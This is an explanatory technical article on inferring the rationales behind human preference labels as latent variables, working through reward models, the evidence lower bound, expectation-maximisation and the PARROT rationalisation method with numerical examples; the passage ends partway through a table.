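# Inferring the reasons behind pairwise preferences with an evidence lower bound

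## What does it mean to treat the reason for a preference as a hidden variable?

Companies that build language models and image generators collect preference data in bulk. A person reads a request, looks at two outputs that a model produced for it, and picks the one they like better. Developers then train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions to improve the first, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The stored record normally holds the request, the two outputs and the choice, but not the reason for it. Several research groups now treat the reason as a latent variable, a quantity that is part of a statistical model but isn't recorded in the data, and try to infer it from the choice.

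### One comparison and its label

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) presents a preference dataset and its annotator guidelines, which include a worked example. The example compares two answers to a request for four actions that increase the emission of oxygen, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. The first answer lists planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants, marked d to g. The second lists photosynthesis, respiration, exercise and forestation, marked with capitals from D to G. The first answer is labelled much better.

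Here the guidelines also give a reason for the preference, which most datasets lack. The second answer ignores the instruction about lower case, gets respiration wrong (respiration consumes oxygen), and is incoherent. Without that reason, many other explanations would fit the label. The second answer is also much longer, so a preference for short answers would explain the choice equally well. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) make this point about length in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. One person picks the longer response because it is comprehensive, another picks the shorter because it is concise, and a model that receives only the choices may learn the wrong cue.

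*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes an odder case, from a dataset that pairs each choice with a record of where the annotator looked while reading. The prompt asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The annotator marked the other as more helpful, although it said that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon", and the annotator's gaze had concentrated on that phrase. The annotator may have found the phrase funny, or may have been baffled by it and chosen the response for something else it contained, so the reason is still a guess even with the eye movements recorded.

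People also differ in what they want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday requests. The researchers had curated three of the responses to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, so two annotators who give the same label may have quite different reasons for it.

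### Reward models, with and without reasoning

A reward model is a model that developers train on preferences to score outputs or to predict which output people prefer. Let x stand for the whole comparison, meaning the request together with outputs A and B, and let y stand for the recorded preference, either A ≻ B ("A is preferred to B") or B ≻ A. Most reward models rest on a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output gets a single score r, and the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

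P(A ≻ B | x) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become probable, by minimising the average of this loss over the dataset:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

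The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin, so training adjusts the model most on its mistakes. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual scorer, a language model with one extra layer that turns its final internal state into a number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) keeps the Bradley–Terry rule but replaces the separate scorer's r(A) with β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)), where π is the language model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy and β is a constant. An output's score then measures how much more probable training has made it.

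This loss does not distinguish a good reason for a choice from an accidental one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested Bradley–Terry reward models on pairs of correct and flawed answers. The model trained on English data picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but 59.8% of the time when only the flawed answer was verbose. A similar model trained on multilingual data fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, which suggests that the size of the drop depends a good deal on the training data. Still, the English model had evidently learned something about length that its annotators would not have given as their reason.

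Generative reward models instead write out their reasoning before they give a score or a verdict. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* describes an early design in which the model writes a critique of a response, then computes a scalar score from the response and the critique. Compared with classic reward models, this raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) divides generative reward models into two designs. A pairwise model receives both outputs in one prompt, compares them in writing and names the winner. A pointwise model reasons about each output separately and scores it, and the output with the higher score wins.

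Mahan and colleagues asked an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to judge pairs from a general dataset. It agreed with the labels 52.25% of the time when it answered directly, just above the 50% expected by chance, and 67.75% of the time when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over 32 attempts. After training, the advantage disappeared on data of the same kind: a Bradley–Terry model, a generative model without reasoning and the best generative model with reasoning all scored 73–74%. The case for generative models was stronger on unfamiliar data. In the newer HelpSteer3 experiments, the best generative models beat the best Bradley–Terry models by 84.2% to 82.4% on one benchmark and by 75.1% to 73.7% on another, but used more than a hundred times as much computation per judgement.

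Developers commonly train these models with a crude signal: 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Feng and colleagues object that this treats a human preference like the answer to an arithmetic problem and leaves the reasoning outside the statistical model of the data. Preference datasets contain no reasoning text, so a probability model that includes such text has to treat it as a hidden variable.

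### Asking people for their reasons

Instead of inferring reasons, researchers can ask annotators to write them down, though this practice is recent. HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has more than 160,000 labelled pairs and no explanations. When HelpSteer2-Preference came out in October 2024 with 7,118 pairs, its creators believed it was the first open general-purpose preference dataset with human-written justifications. HelpSteer3-Preference followed with 40,476 comparisons and used more than 6,400 annotators, who wrote 10 to 50 words to justify a choice. Zhang and colleagues' dataset has 233,319 comparisons, and 44% of the annotations include an explanation.

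So written reasons are no longer rare in absolute terms, at least for chat, but they are still rare for images. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which builds reward models for image generation and editing, calls human rationales prohibitively expensive at scale, and the 80,000 pairs it uses have only labels. The reasons people do write can also be thin. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about half of the sentences that state a preference contain the word "because", and the rest name a winner without explaining the choice in the same sentence.

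Written reasons don't reliably improve a reward model either. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the HelpSteer2 comparisons. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench when trained to produce the full human justification and then the verdict, and 90.0 when trained to produce only the verdict. The researchers suspect that the model learned why one response was better more effectively on its own than from the human explanations. They also caution that the dataset was small and the justifications free-form, so the two-point gap shouldn't be given much weight.

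Earlier research met the same difficulty. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, studied rationales in the form of highlighted passages that justify an answer to a reading question. On one dataset, a model answered 74% of questions correctly when given only the highlighted passages and 68% when given the full text. Although the passages were clearly useful, earlier attempts to train on them had mostly failed to raise accuracy, and Carton and colleagues' own improved methods gained between 0.4% and 3%. For about a quarter of the questions, the human rationale led the model to a wrong answer, including some questions it would have got right from the full text. On another dataset accuracy came close to 100%, probably because annotators had followed different instructions depending on the label, so the form of an explanation could reveal the answer.

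If people won't write the reasons, a machine can. Just and colleagues prompted an off-the-shelf language model to explain each recorded choice, stored its text next to the label, and added a term to the direct preference optimisation loss. Writing z for the rationale, the text that explains why one output is preferred to the other, their model of the data is

P(y, z | x) = P(y | x) · P(z | x, y)

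The preference comes first and the rationale follows from it. The loss rewards the language model for assigning high probability to both the recorded preference and the stored rationale. The authors reported that this version needed as little as a third of the data that the ordinary method used. Statistically, though, the rationale z is just another column in the dataset. Training treats whatever the machine wrote as the reason, and no step tests whether some other text would explain the choice better.

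### The generative story

Inference starts from the opposite factorisation. Imagine that each recorded preference came about in two steps. Given the comparison x, the model first draws a rationale z from a distribution P(z|x). Then, given x and that rationale, it draws a preference y from P(y|x,z). The joint probability is

P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

This is algebraically equivalent to Just and colleagues' 2024 version, because the chain rule of probability allows either order. But a developer would build a different model from each. In the 2024 version, the model predicts y without using the rationale z, so deleting every rationale at test time would not change its predictions. In the generative version, the model has to use the rationale to predict y.

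The dataset contains x and y but no z. To find the probability that the model gives to a recorded preference, one has to add up all the ways in which it could have arisen:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The oxygen example, simplified to three possible rationales, shows how this works. The recorded choice is y = "the first answer is better", and the prior and likelihood values are invented.

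| Rationale z | Prior | Likelihood of the recorded choice | Product | True posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second answer uses capitals against instructions | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.664 |
| The second answer is wrong about respiration | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.252 |
| The second answer explains more of the science | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.084 |

The prior over rationales, P(z|x), is the distribution of rationales that the model would write without knowing the preference. The likelihood, P(y|x,z), is the probability of the recorded preference once the rationale is fixed. Multiplying the two and adding down the column gives P(y|x) = 0.715. Dividing each product by that total gives the true posterior, the distribution of rationales that the model implies once the preference is known:

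P(z | x, y) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z) / P(y | x)

The label nearly rules out the third rationale, which predicted the opposite choice, but it barely separates the first two. The capitals were 2.5 times as probable as the respiration error before the label was known and are 2.6 times as probable afterwards. When two rationales both predict the annotator's choice, their relative probability comes almost entirely from the model's prior.

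One more definition is necessary, a measure of how far apart two distributions over rationales are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_z q(z) · log( q(z) / p(z) )

The divergence is the average, over rationales drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio between a rationale's probability under q and its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, positive otherwise, and infinite if q allows a rationale that p rules out. Its value can depend on the direction. In the table, it is 0.14 from the posterior to the prior and 0.19 from the prior to the posterior.

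### Why nobody can compute the sum

Real rationales are free text, so summing over all of them exactly is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that make up a language model's input and output), there are 10^500 possible rationales of 100 tokens, and each would need its own run of the model.

One can estimate P(y|x) roughly with little compute by sampling a hundred rationales from the prior and averaging the resulting probabilities of y. Since each probability lies between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.05. Training is harder. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* that the gradient of log P(y|x), the direction in which to adjust the model, is an average over the true posterior. Training therefore needs rationales weighted by how well they account for the recorded choice, and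 the formula for those weights has the uncomputable sum in its denominator. When the model gives a recorded preference low probability, few samples from the prior will support it, and the gradient estimate then depends on those few. The usual solution is to replace the true posterior with a tractable distribution q(z|x,y) and maximise a computable lower bound on log P(y|x).

### Reasons before judgements, and two meanings of "explanation"

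The generative story puts the rationale before the judgement. In an appendix to *RationalRewards*, Wang and colleagues describe this as a causal assumption that the rationale mediates the preference. The order is natural for a language model, which generates text one token at a time and can write its reasoning before its verdict. It is much less clear that people work that way. Wang and colleagues compare inferring the rationale z from a known preference y to human experts setting out their evidence after forming an initial judgement. This is mathematically consistent, because one can infer a cause from its effect, as a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. But if annotators judge first and find reasons later, the generative story describes only the reward model.

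The HelpSteer2 justifications hint at the mismatch. In 57.6% of them the verdict appears only in the first sentence, and in just 7.3% only in the last. To train their model, the researchers rearranged the text so that the elaboration came first and the verdict after it. (The order on the page need not be the order in the annotator's head, of course.)

"Explanation" can mean either a text that lets one predict the choice or the consideration that in fact moved the person. *RationalRewards* explicitly uses the first meaning, known as predictive sufficiency, and counts a rationale as valid if it contains enough information to predict y from x. The sentence "the first answer is better" would meet that standard. So would a complaint about capital letters, even if the annotator never noticed the capitals and objected only to the biology.

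Many labels also combine the judgements of several people, who may have had different reasons, so z cannot be any one person's reason. HelpSteer2-Preference collected three to five judgements for each pair, kept the three that agreed most closely and averaged them. Agreement among the raw judgements was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outliers, pairs with wide disagreement and near-ties. Whether inferred rationales ever match real ones has to be tested empirically, because a high probability for y does not show that they do.

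People have still tried to recover reasons directly. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) showed the language model GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons, each with the user's choice, and asked it why the user had made that choice. This worked better than asking the model to make the choice itself, and it produced a list of 4,469 distinct preferences.

### Where the idea comes from

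Text classifiers used hidden rationales years before reward models did. In 2016 Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola built a two-part classifier, which Carton and colleagues describe in detail. An extractor selects some of the words in a document, and a predictor guesses the label from those words alone. Nobody marks the right words in advance, so the extractor learns from whether the predictor succeeds, with a penalty for every word it keeps. The design was unstable, and the extractor often ended up keeping every word or none. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, in which a language model writes its rationales instead of selecting words. The model reasons through problems with known answers and is trained on the reasoning that reaches the right answer. When it fails, it receives the answer as a hint and reasons backwards. Lee and colleagues place two later methods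 in the same line of work, one from 2023 that samples rationales to fit both the model and the known answer, and one from 2025 that applies reinforcement learning to latent reasoning in mathematical proofs. In reward modelling, Feng and colleagues wrote latent reasoning into the Bradley–Terry probability in 2025. In 2026 *RationalRewards*, working on images, and Lee and colleagues, working on text, both started from P(z|x) · P(y|x,z) and derived a lower bound on log P(y|x).

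## What does the evidence lower bound break down into?

The sum over rationales is infeasible, so variational inference uses the tractable distribution q to compute a lower bound on log P(y|x). Statisticians call the probability of the observed data the evidence, so this bound is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It equals a prediction term minus a KL term. The prediction term is high when rationales drawn from q make the recorded preference probable, and the KL term is large when q differs greatly from the prior over rationales.

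The technique is much older than language models. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, trace it to a procedure Peterson and Anderson devised for a neural network in 1987. The mathematics doesn't require the hidden variable to be text.

The oxygen comparison can serve as a test case again. The priors stay as they were, and the invented likelihoods change slightly so that the totals come out round:

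| Rationale z | Prior | Likelihood of the recorded choice | Product | True posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals against instructions | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Wrong about respiration | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Explains more of the science | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The products add up to P(y|x) = 0.60, and log 0.60 = −0.511 (all logarithms here are natural). With only three rationales, the sum is easy to compute, so we can check the bound against the true value.

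### From the sum to the bound

The derivation starts from the quantity that training ought to maximise:

log P(y|x) = log Σ_z P(y, z | x)

Multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(z|x,y), written q(z) for short:

log P(y|x) = log Σ_z q(z) · P(y, z | x) / q(z) = log E_q[ P(y, z | x) / q(z) ]

E_q means the average over rationales drawn from q. Rewriting the sum over all texts as an average keeps its value the same but lets us estimate it from samples. If q is the prior, the ratio inside the brackets reduces to the likelihood, which is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1 depending on the rationale. Its average under the prior is 0.60, the same as the original sum.

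The next step moves the logarithm inside the average. The curve of the logarithm bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is always at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality. The numbers 0.1 and 0.9, for instance, have an average of 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.693, while their logarithms average −1.204. Applied to the ratio, the inequality gives

log P(y|x) ≥ E_q[ log ( P(y, z | x) / q(z) ) ] = ELBO

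With the prior as q, the right-hand side is −0.846, below the true −0.511.

The point of giving up that much accuracy is that the new quantity is easy to estimate. Draw a rationale from q, compute the logarithm of its ratio, repeat, and take the mean. The estimate is correct on average even with a single sample. The logarithm of a sample mean lacks this property, because noise in the mean pulls its logarithm down. (One can still average several ratios before taking the logarithm, which gives a tighter bound, as Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, do for robots.)

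It remains to split the joint probability. The generative story gives P(y, z | x) = P(z|x) · P(y|x,z), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ELBO = E_q[ log P(y|x,z) + log P(z|x) − log q(z) ]

ELBO = E_q[ log P(y|x,z) ] − KL( q(z|x,y) ‖ P(z|x) )

The first average is the prediction term. The other two terms combine into the KL divergence from q to the prior. In *RationalRewards*, Wang and colleagues use the same derivation, step by step, for preferences between images. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* for questions with reference answers, where z is the model's reasoning and y is the answer.

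### What each term rewards

The prediction term is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference, given a rationale drawn from q. It is at most zero, and equals zero only if the model assigns that preference probability 1 for every rationale q produces. Maximizing this term alone would put all of q's probability on whichever rationale best predicts the recorded preference. That rationale could be a real observation about the two answers or just the sentence "the first answer is better".

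The KL term discourages this. It is zero when q equals the prior and grows as q puts more probability on rationales that the model would seldom write without being given the label. Suppose the bare sentence has a prior probability of one in a thousand and predicts the label perfectly. A q that always produced it would score 0 on the prediction term but incur a KL penalty of log 1000 = 6.9, which would far outweigh the gain in prediction. But the penalty is only this large because the sentence is rare under the prior. If the model wrote it 30% of the time without the label, the penalty would be 1.2.

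Blei and colleagues describe the two terms as the usual Bayesian balance between the likelihood and the prior. The table shows this balance for four choices of q in the example. Its second column lists the probabilities for the capitals, respiration and science rationales, in that order.

| Choice of q | Probabilities | Prediction term | KL term | ELBO | Gap to −0.511 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | −0.846 | 0 | −0.846 | 0.335 |
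| The prior with the science rationale removed | 0.714, 0.286, 0 | −0.221 | 0.357 | −0.578 | 0.067 |
| Everything on the capitals | 1, 0, 0 | −0.105 | 0.693 | −0.799 | 0.288 |
| The true posterior | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | −0.296 | 0.215 | −0.511 | 0 |

(The third row is off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

Using the prior makes the KL term zero, but 30% of the samples are then the science rationale, which makes the recorded choice improbable and lowers the prediction term. Lee and colleagues use the prior in their reward model, so their training objective is just the prediction term.

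Removing the science rationale and rescaling the other two raises the KL term by 0.357 and improves the prediction term by 0.624. This crude edit closes most of the gap. Putting all the probability on the capitals rationale predicts the label better than any other q in the table, but the bound is hardly better than the prior's. This q excludes rationales that hold half the prior probability, which adds 0.693 to the KL term. The true posterior has a worse prediction term than either of these two but a higher bound, even though it assigns 5% probability to a rationale that favors the opposite label.

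Because a preference label has only two possible values, there is a limit to how much it should shift the distribution over rationales. For any rationale z, the true posterior divided by the prior equals P(y|x,z) / P(y|x). The likelihood P(y|x,z) is at most 1, so this ratio is at most 1 / P(y|x), and the KL divergence from the true posterior to the prior is at most −log P(y|x). In the example, this limit is 0.511 and the actual divergence is 0.215. If the model gives both labels equal probability, the limit is 0.693.

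If q comes from a different language model, the KL term can easily exceed that ceiling, because two models phrase things differently whether or not they are given the label. Suppose the difference in phrasing adds 0.1 to the KL term per token, on average. A 200-token rationale then adds 20, and the ELBO lies below −20 even though the true log-probability may be −0.5. The ELBO is still a lower bound on log P(y|x), but it is useless as an estimate of it.

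### How far the bound falls short

The last column of the table isn't just a leftover. It has an exact formula, which follows from the definition of the KL divergence from q to the true posterior:

KL( q ‖ P(z|x,y) ) = E_q[ log q(z) − log P(z|x,y) ]

By Bayes' rule, P(z|x,y) = P(y, z | x) / P(y|x). Substituting this gives

KL( q ‖ P(z|x,y) ) = E_q[ log q(z) − log P(y, z | x) ] + log P(y|x) = −ELBO + log P(y|x)

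Rearranged, this is

log P(y|x) = ELBO + KL( q(z|x,y) ‖ P(z|x,y) )

A KL divergence is never negative, so the equation gives a second proof of the bound that doesn't need Jensen's inequality. Blei and colleagues prefer this proof and note that the early literature used Jensen's inequality.

For the prior, the formula gives 0.5 · log(0.5/0.75) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.2) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.05) = −0.203 + 0 + 0.538 = 0.335. This divergence is mainly due to the science rationale, which the prior produces six times as often as the posterior does. Without that rationale, the divergence is 0.714 · log(0.714/0.75) + 0.286 · log(0.286/0.2) = 0.067. With all the probability on the capitals rationale, it is log(1/0.75) = 0.288, and for the true posterior it is zero. All four values match the table.

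When q(z) is the true posterior, the lower bound equals the log evidence, because the ratio P(y, z | x) / q(z) is 0.60 for every z (0.45/0.75, 0.12/0.20 and 0.03/0.05). Jensen's inequality leaves a gap only when the averaged quantity varies.

The first step of the derivation divided by q, which is zero in places for the two choices that leave out a rationale. For these choices, the average of the ratio under q covers only the rationales that q can produce. Without the science rationale, it is 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57, not 0.60. The bound still holds because log 0.57 is below log 0.60, but the shortfall now has two sources. Of the 0.067, about 0.051 comes from omitting the rationale and 0.016 from giving the remaining two the wrong proportions. When q puts all its probability on the capitals rationale, the ratio can't vary, so the whole shortfall of 0.288 comes from omission.

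While the model stays fixed, log P(y|x) is constant, so raising the ELBO by changing q is the same as bringing q closer to the true posterior. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this to describe the ideal q for a model that reasons about questions with checkable answers. This ideal q is the prior with each piece of reasoning reweighted by its chance of leading to a correct answer, just as the label reweights rationales here.

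Comparing two different models by their bounds is much riskier. Suppose a second model ignores rationales and gives each output a 50% chance of being preferred. Its log-probability is −0.693, and since its rationales carry no information about the label, its true posterior equals its prior. With the prior as q, its ELBO is therefore also −0.693. The model in the example is better, because it gives the observed preference a probability of 0.60, but its ELBO with the same choice of q is only −0.846. Ranking the two by their bounds would favor the worse model. Blei and colleagues warn that although statisticians do select models by the bound, and it sometimes works, theory doesn't justify it.

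The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Both divergences in this section average over q, so the penalty is limited when q never produces some plausible rationale. For example, dropping the science rationale added only 0.067 to the gap, even though the true posterior gives that rationale a probability of one in twenty. More generally, Blei and colleagues report that variational inference usually underestimates the spread of the posterior.

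Wen and colleagues argue that the same asymmetry causes a practical problem. During training q is conditioned on the answer, but at test time the model has to write from its prior. A small KL term keeps q away from text that is improbable under the prior, but doesn't make q cover all the text that is probable under it. In the example, the model writes the science rationale 30% of the time, but if q omits that rationale, the model isn't trained to judge from it. Wen and colleagues therefore train on an equal mixture of the prior and a q conditioned on the answer, blended token by token. If each rationale in the example were a single token, mixing the prior with the true posterior would give probabilities of 0.625, 0.20 and 0.175 and an ELBO of −0.616. This bound is looser than the posterior's, but the mixture has better coverage. On mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks, their method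 improved on the strongest comparable baseline by 2.3%.

### The entropy form, and how many terms there are

The ELBO has a second form that groups the same pieces differently. Keep the joint probability whole, and what remains is −E_q[log q(z)], the entropy of q:

ELBO = E_q[ log P(y, z | x) ] + H(q), where H(q) = −Σ_z q(z) · log q(z)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when q always produces the same rationale and largest when q gives all rationales equal probability. With three rationales, the maximum is log 3 ≈ 1.099.

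The expected log joint is an average of three fixed numbers, weighted by q: −0.799 for the capitals, −2.120 for respiration and −3.507 for the science. Without the entropy, the best q would always put all its weight on the rationale with the highest joint probability. The entropy term favors giving some weight to the others too. The true posterior has an expected log joint of −1.198, lower than the −0.799 for the capitals alone, but its entropy of 0.687 brings the bound up to −0.511. *Variational Bayes* (2019), a report on these methods, also describes the entropy as an incentive for q to spread out.

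Spreading probability across rationales raises the ELBO only up to a point. A q that gave each of the three rationales a third of the probability would have the maximum entropy but an ELBO of −1.043, lower than any in the table. The best q is exactly as spread out as the true posterior. This matters for preferences because several reasons often fit one label, and an explainer that always returns the most probable one omits the others.

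The entropy term in the second form comes from the KL term in the first, since KL(q ‖ P(z|x)) = −H(q) − E_q[log P(z|x)]. The two forms are always equal.

*RationalRewards* says in its main text that the ELBO "decomposes into three terms", each corresponding to a stage of the training pipeline, but the equation it refers to has only two. The appendix lists the three items as constructing q, maximising the prediction term and minimising the KL term. Constructing q is necessary, but it isn't a term of the bound. It determines which distribution the two terms average over, so a better q raises the bound only through its net effect on those terms. Moving q from the prior to the true posterior raises the prediction term by 0.549 and the KL term by 0.215, so the bound rises by 0.335 (again with a little rounding).

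If we expand the KL term, the ELBO is the expected log-likelihood plus the expected log-prior plus the entropy. A line in the appendix of *RationalRewards* shows these three terms together. They don't correspond to the three stages. For the true posterior, the terms are −0.296, −0.902 and 0.687.

Some other models have a bound with three parts. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) describes a system with two hidden quantities: a numerical vector that represents a line of thought, and the written reasoning that follows from it. Its bound has a likelihood term that keeps the vector and the text consistent, a KL term that keeps the vector close to its prior, and an entropy term for the text, meant to stop the system from committing too early to a single solution. The preference model here has only one hidden quantity, whose entropy is already part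 of the KL term.

### Improving q and the model in turn

So far the model has stayed fixed while q varied, but training has to improve both. The classic method alternates between them. Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin gave it a general form in 1977 and named it expectation-maximisation, or EM. The E step holds the model fixed and sets q to the true posterior, which maximises the ELBO. The M step holds q fixed and changes the model to maximise the ELBO.

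The entropy of q doesn't depend on the model, so the M step only has to maximise E_q[log P(y, z | x)]. For a language model, this means ordinary fine-tuning on rationales drawn from q, each followed by the recorded preference. Wang and colleagues train their student with this loss, on rationales that a teacher wrote beforehand.

In the example, the E step sets q to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and the ELBO rises to −0.511. Suppose the M step can change only the prior over rationales. The best new prior is then q itself, which reduces the KL term to zero and raises the ELBO to −0.296. The probability of the recorded choice rises to 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.20 · 0.6 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.80, whose logarithm is −0.223. The bound is no longer exact because changing the prior also changed the true posterior, but another E step would close the gap. A second full round raises the probability to 0.85. With more rounds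 it approaches 0.90, the likelihood under the capitals rationale, which by then has almost all of the prior. A real model can't fit a separate prior to each comparison this freely, because it uses the same parameters to generate rationales for all of them.

The log-probability can't fall during this process. Teh, in *Probabilistic and Bayesian Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the proof as a chain of three comparisons, shown here with the numbers from the first round:

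- After the E step, the ELBO equals the old log-probability (both −0.511).
- The M step can only raise the ELBO (to −0.296).
- The new log-probability is at least as high as the new ELBO (−0.223 against −0.296).

So the new log-probability is at least as high as the old one. However, Teh warns that EM may still converge to a poor local maximum, where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere.

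The M step doesn't have to maximize the ELBO either, because the chain of inequalities still holds after any change to the model that raises it. Neal and Hinton (1998), in *A View of the EM Algorithm*, showed that both steps increase the same function, which can be written as the ELBO. One can therefore improve q for some of the data, update the model, and return to the rest later. In a small test on mixture models, this incremental version converged faster than the standard one. A preference dataset has a separate hidden rationale for every comparison, so a developer can infer rationales for one batch at a time instead of redoing the whole dataset before each update.

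An inexact E step is more dangerous because the first link of the chain no longer holds. In the worst case in the example, q always produces the science rationale, and the ELBO starts at −3.507. An M step on the prior alone then moves all of the model's probability to that rationale. This raises the ELBO by 1.2, to −2.303, but lowers the probability of the recorded choice from 0.60 to 0.10. The ELBO rises because the model's posterior over rationales now matches q, even though the model has become much worse at predicting the choice.

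With free text, every E step is inexact. Blei and colleagues distinguish EM, which assumes that one can compute averages under the true posterior, from variational inference, which is for cases where one can't. Recent work on language models uses the structure of EM without its guarantee. In *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Xu (2026) treats a model's reasoning on mathematics problems as the hidden variable and replaces the likelihood with a reward. The exact E step would reweight each piece of reasoning by its reward. Xu proves that the expected reward never falls if the E step is exact and the M step doesn't lower the bound, but states that the theorem describes an idealised procedure.

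The practical version samples several attempts at each problem and fine-tunes on them with weights that depend on their rewards. It also subtracts the average weight in each batch, a standard way to reduce noise in reinforcement learning, so attempts with below-average rewards count negatively. No distribution q can give a rationale a negative probability, so the update is only loosely an M step. Across four base models and two mathematics benchmarks, Xu's method still beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in seven of eight comparisons. The margins were under four percentage points, except in one case where GRPO failed to learn.

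Zhou and colleagues keep a separate q and alternate more literally, updating q for a number of steps in each round and then updating the model. Their q starts as a copy of the reasoning model but also receives a correct answer as a hint. To update q, they sample reasoning from the model without the hint, weight each sample by how often it leads to a correct answer, and train q to imitate the weighted samples. They do this instead of maximizing the ELBO, which had behaved unexpectedly in their pilot experiments. Their method reduces the KL divergence in the other direction, from the true posterior to q. If q could match the posterior exactly, the two objectives would have the same solution. Otherwise, a step that improves one can worsen the other, so the proof that the log-probability never falls doesn't cover this procedure either.

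## How are explanations inferred once the preference is known?

The most direct way to build q(z|x,y) is to show a capable model the comparison, tell it which output the person chose, and ask it to explain the choice. Wang and colleagues do this for images in *RationalRewards*. Their method, Preference-Anchored Rationalization (PARROT), starts from a dataset of choices between images, recorded without explanations, and produces a written critique for most of them. They then train a smaller model, also called RationalRewards, to write such critiques without being given the choice. This model came out in April 2026 and scores the output of image generators and editors.

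The comparison x is a user's request and two images, plus a source image if the request is to edit one. The teacher, which writes the training rationales, is Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with 32 billion parameters that takes both images and text. The student is an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Wang and colleagues present every stage of the method as raising the ELBO, though each stage departs from the bound in some way.

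Wang and colleagues began with about 80,000 labelled pairs. Of these, 50,000 are for text-to-image generation and come from the datasets HPDv3 and RapidData. The other 30,000 are for editing and come from a dataset of more than 200,000 pairs that Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *EditReward*. PARROT uses only the label of each pair, but Wu and colleagues also had annotators score each image in the editing data from 1 to 4 on how well it followed the instruction and, separately, on its visual quality. These scores partly record why an image won, so one could check the teacher's critiques against them. Wang and colleagues don't report such a check.

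### Telling the teacher the answer

A teacher that doesn't know the label often favors the wrong image. On Wang and colleagues' five test sets, Qwen3-VL-32B disagrees with the human choice on 24–36% of pairs. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best commercial model they tested, disagrees on 20–28%. A critique favoring the losing image lowers the prediction term, as the science rationale did in the oxygen example.

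Preference anchoring means telling the model that writes the rationale which output the person preferred. PARROT does it for every pair, whereas STaR gives its hint only after the model has failed. The prompt for editing asks the teacher to compare the two edits on four aspects:

- text faithfulness, or how accurately the edit follows the instruction
- image faithfulness, or how well the rest of the source image survives
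- physical and visual quality
- text rendering, if the request involves writing

The list follows a taxonomy by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2) also supplies two of the five test sets. Each aspect has a scale from 1 to 4 with a description of every point. For image faithfulness, 4 means the edit preserves everything relevant in the source, and 1 means it ignores or destroys key elements. The prompt includes an instruction to give decimal scores so that small differences show up.

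A single line follows the scales, "Hint: human preference is:", with the label filled in. The rest of the prompt sets the format, in which the teacher restates the request, goes through the aspects, writing a justification for each, scoring both images and naming a winner, and finishes with a summary. The text-to-image version leaves out image faithfulness because it has no source image.

As an invented example, suppose a user asks an editor to replace a dog with a cat. Edit A has a convincing cat but has lost the fence behind it. Edit B keeps the fence, but its cat has five legs. The annotator chose A. Without the hint the teacher might go either way, and with it the scores might look like this:

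| Aspect | Score A | Score B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
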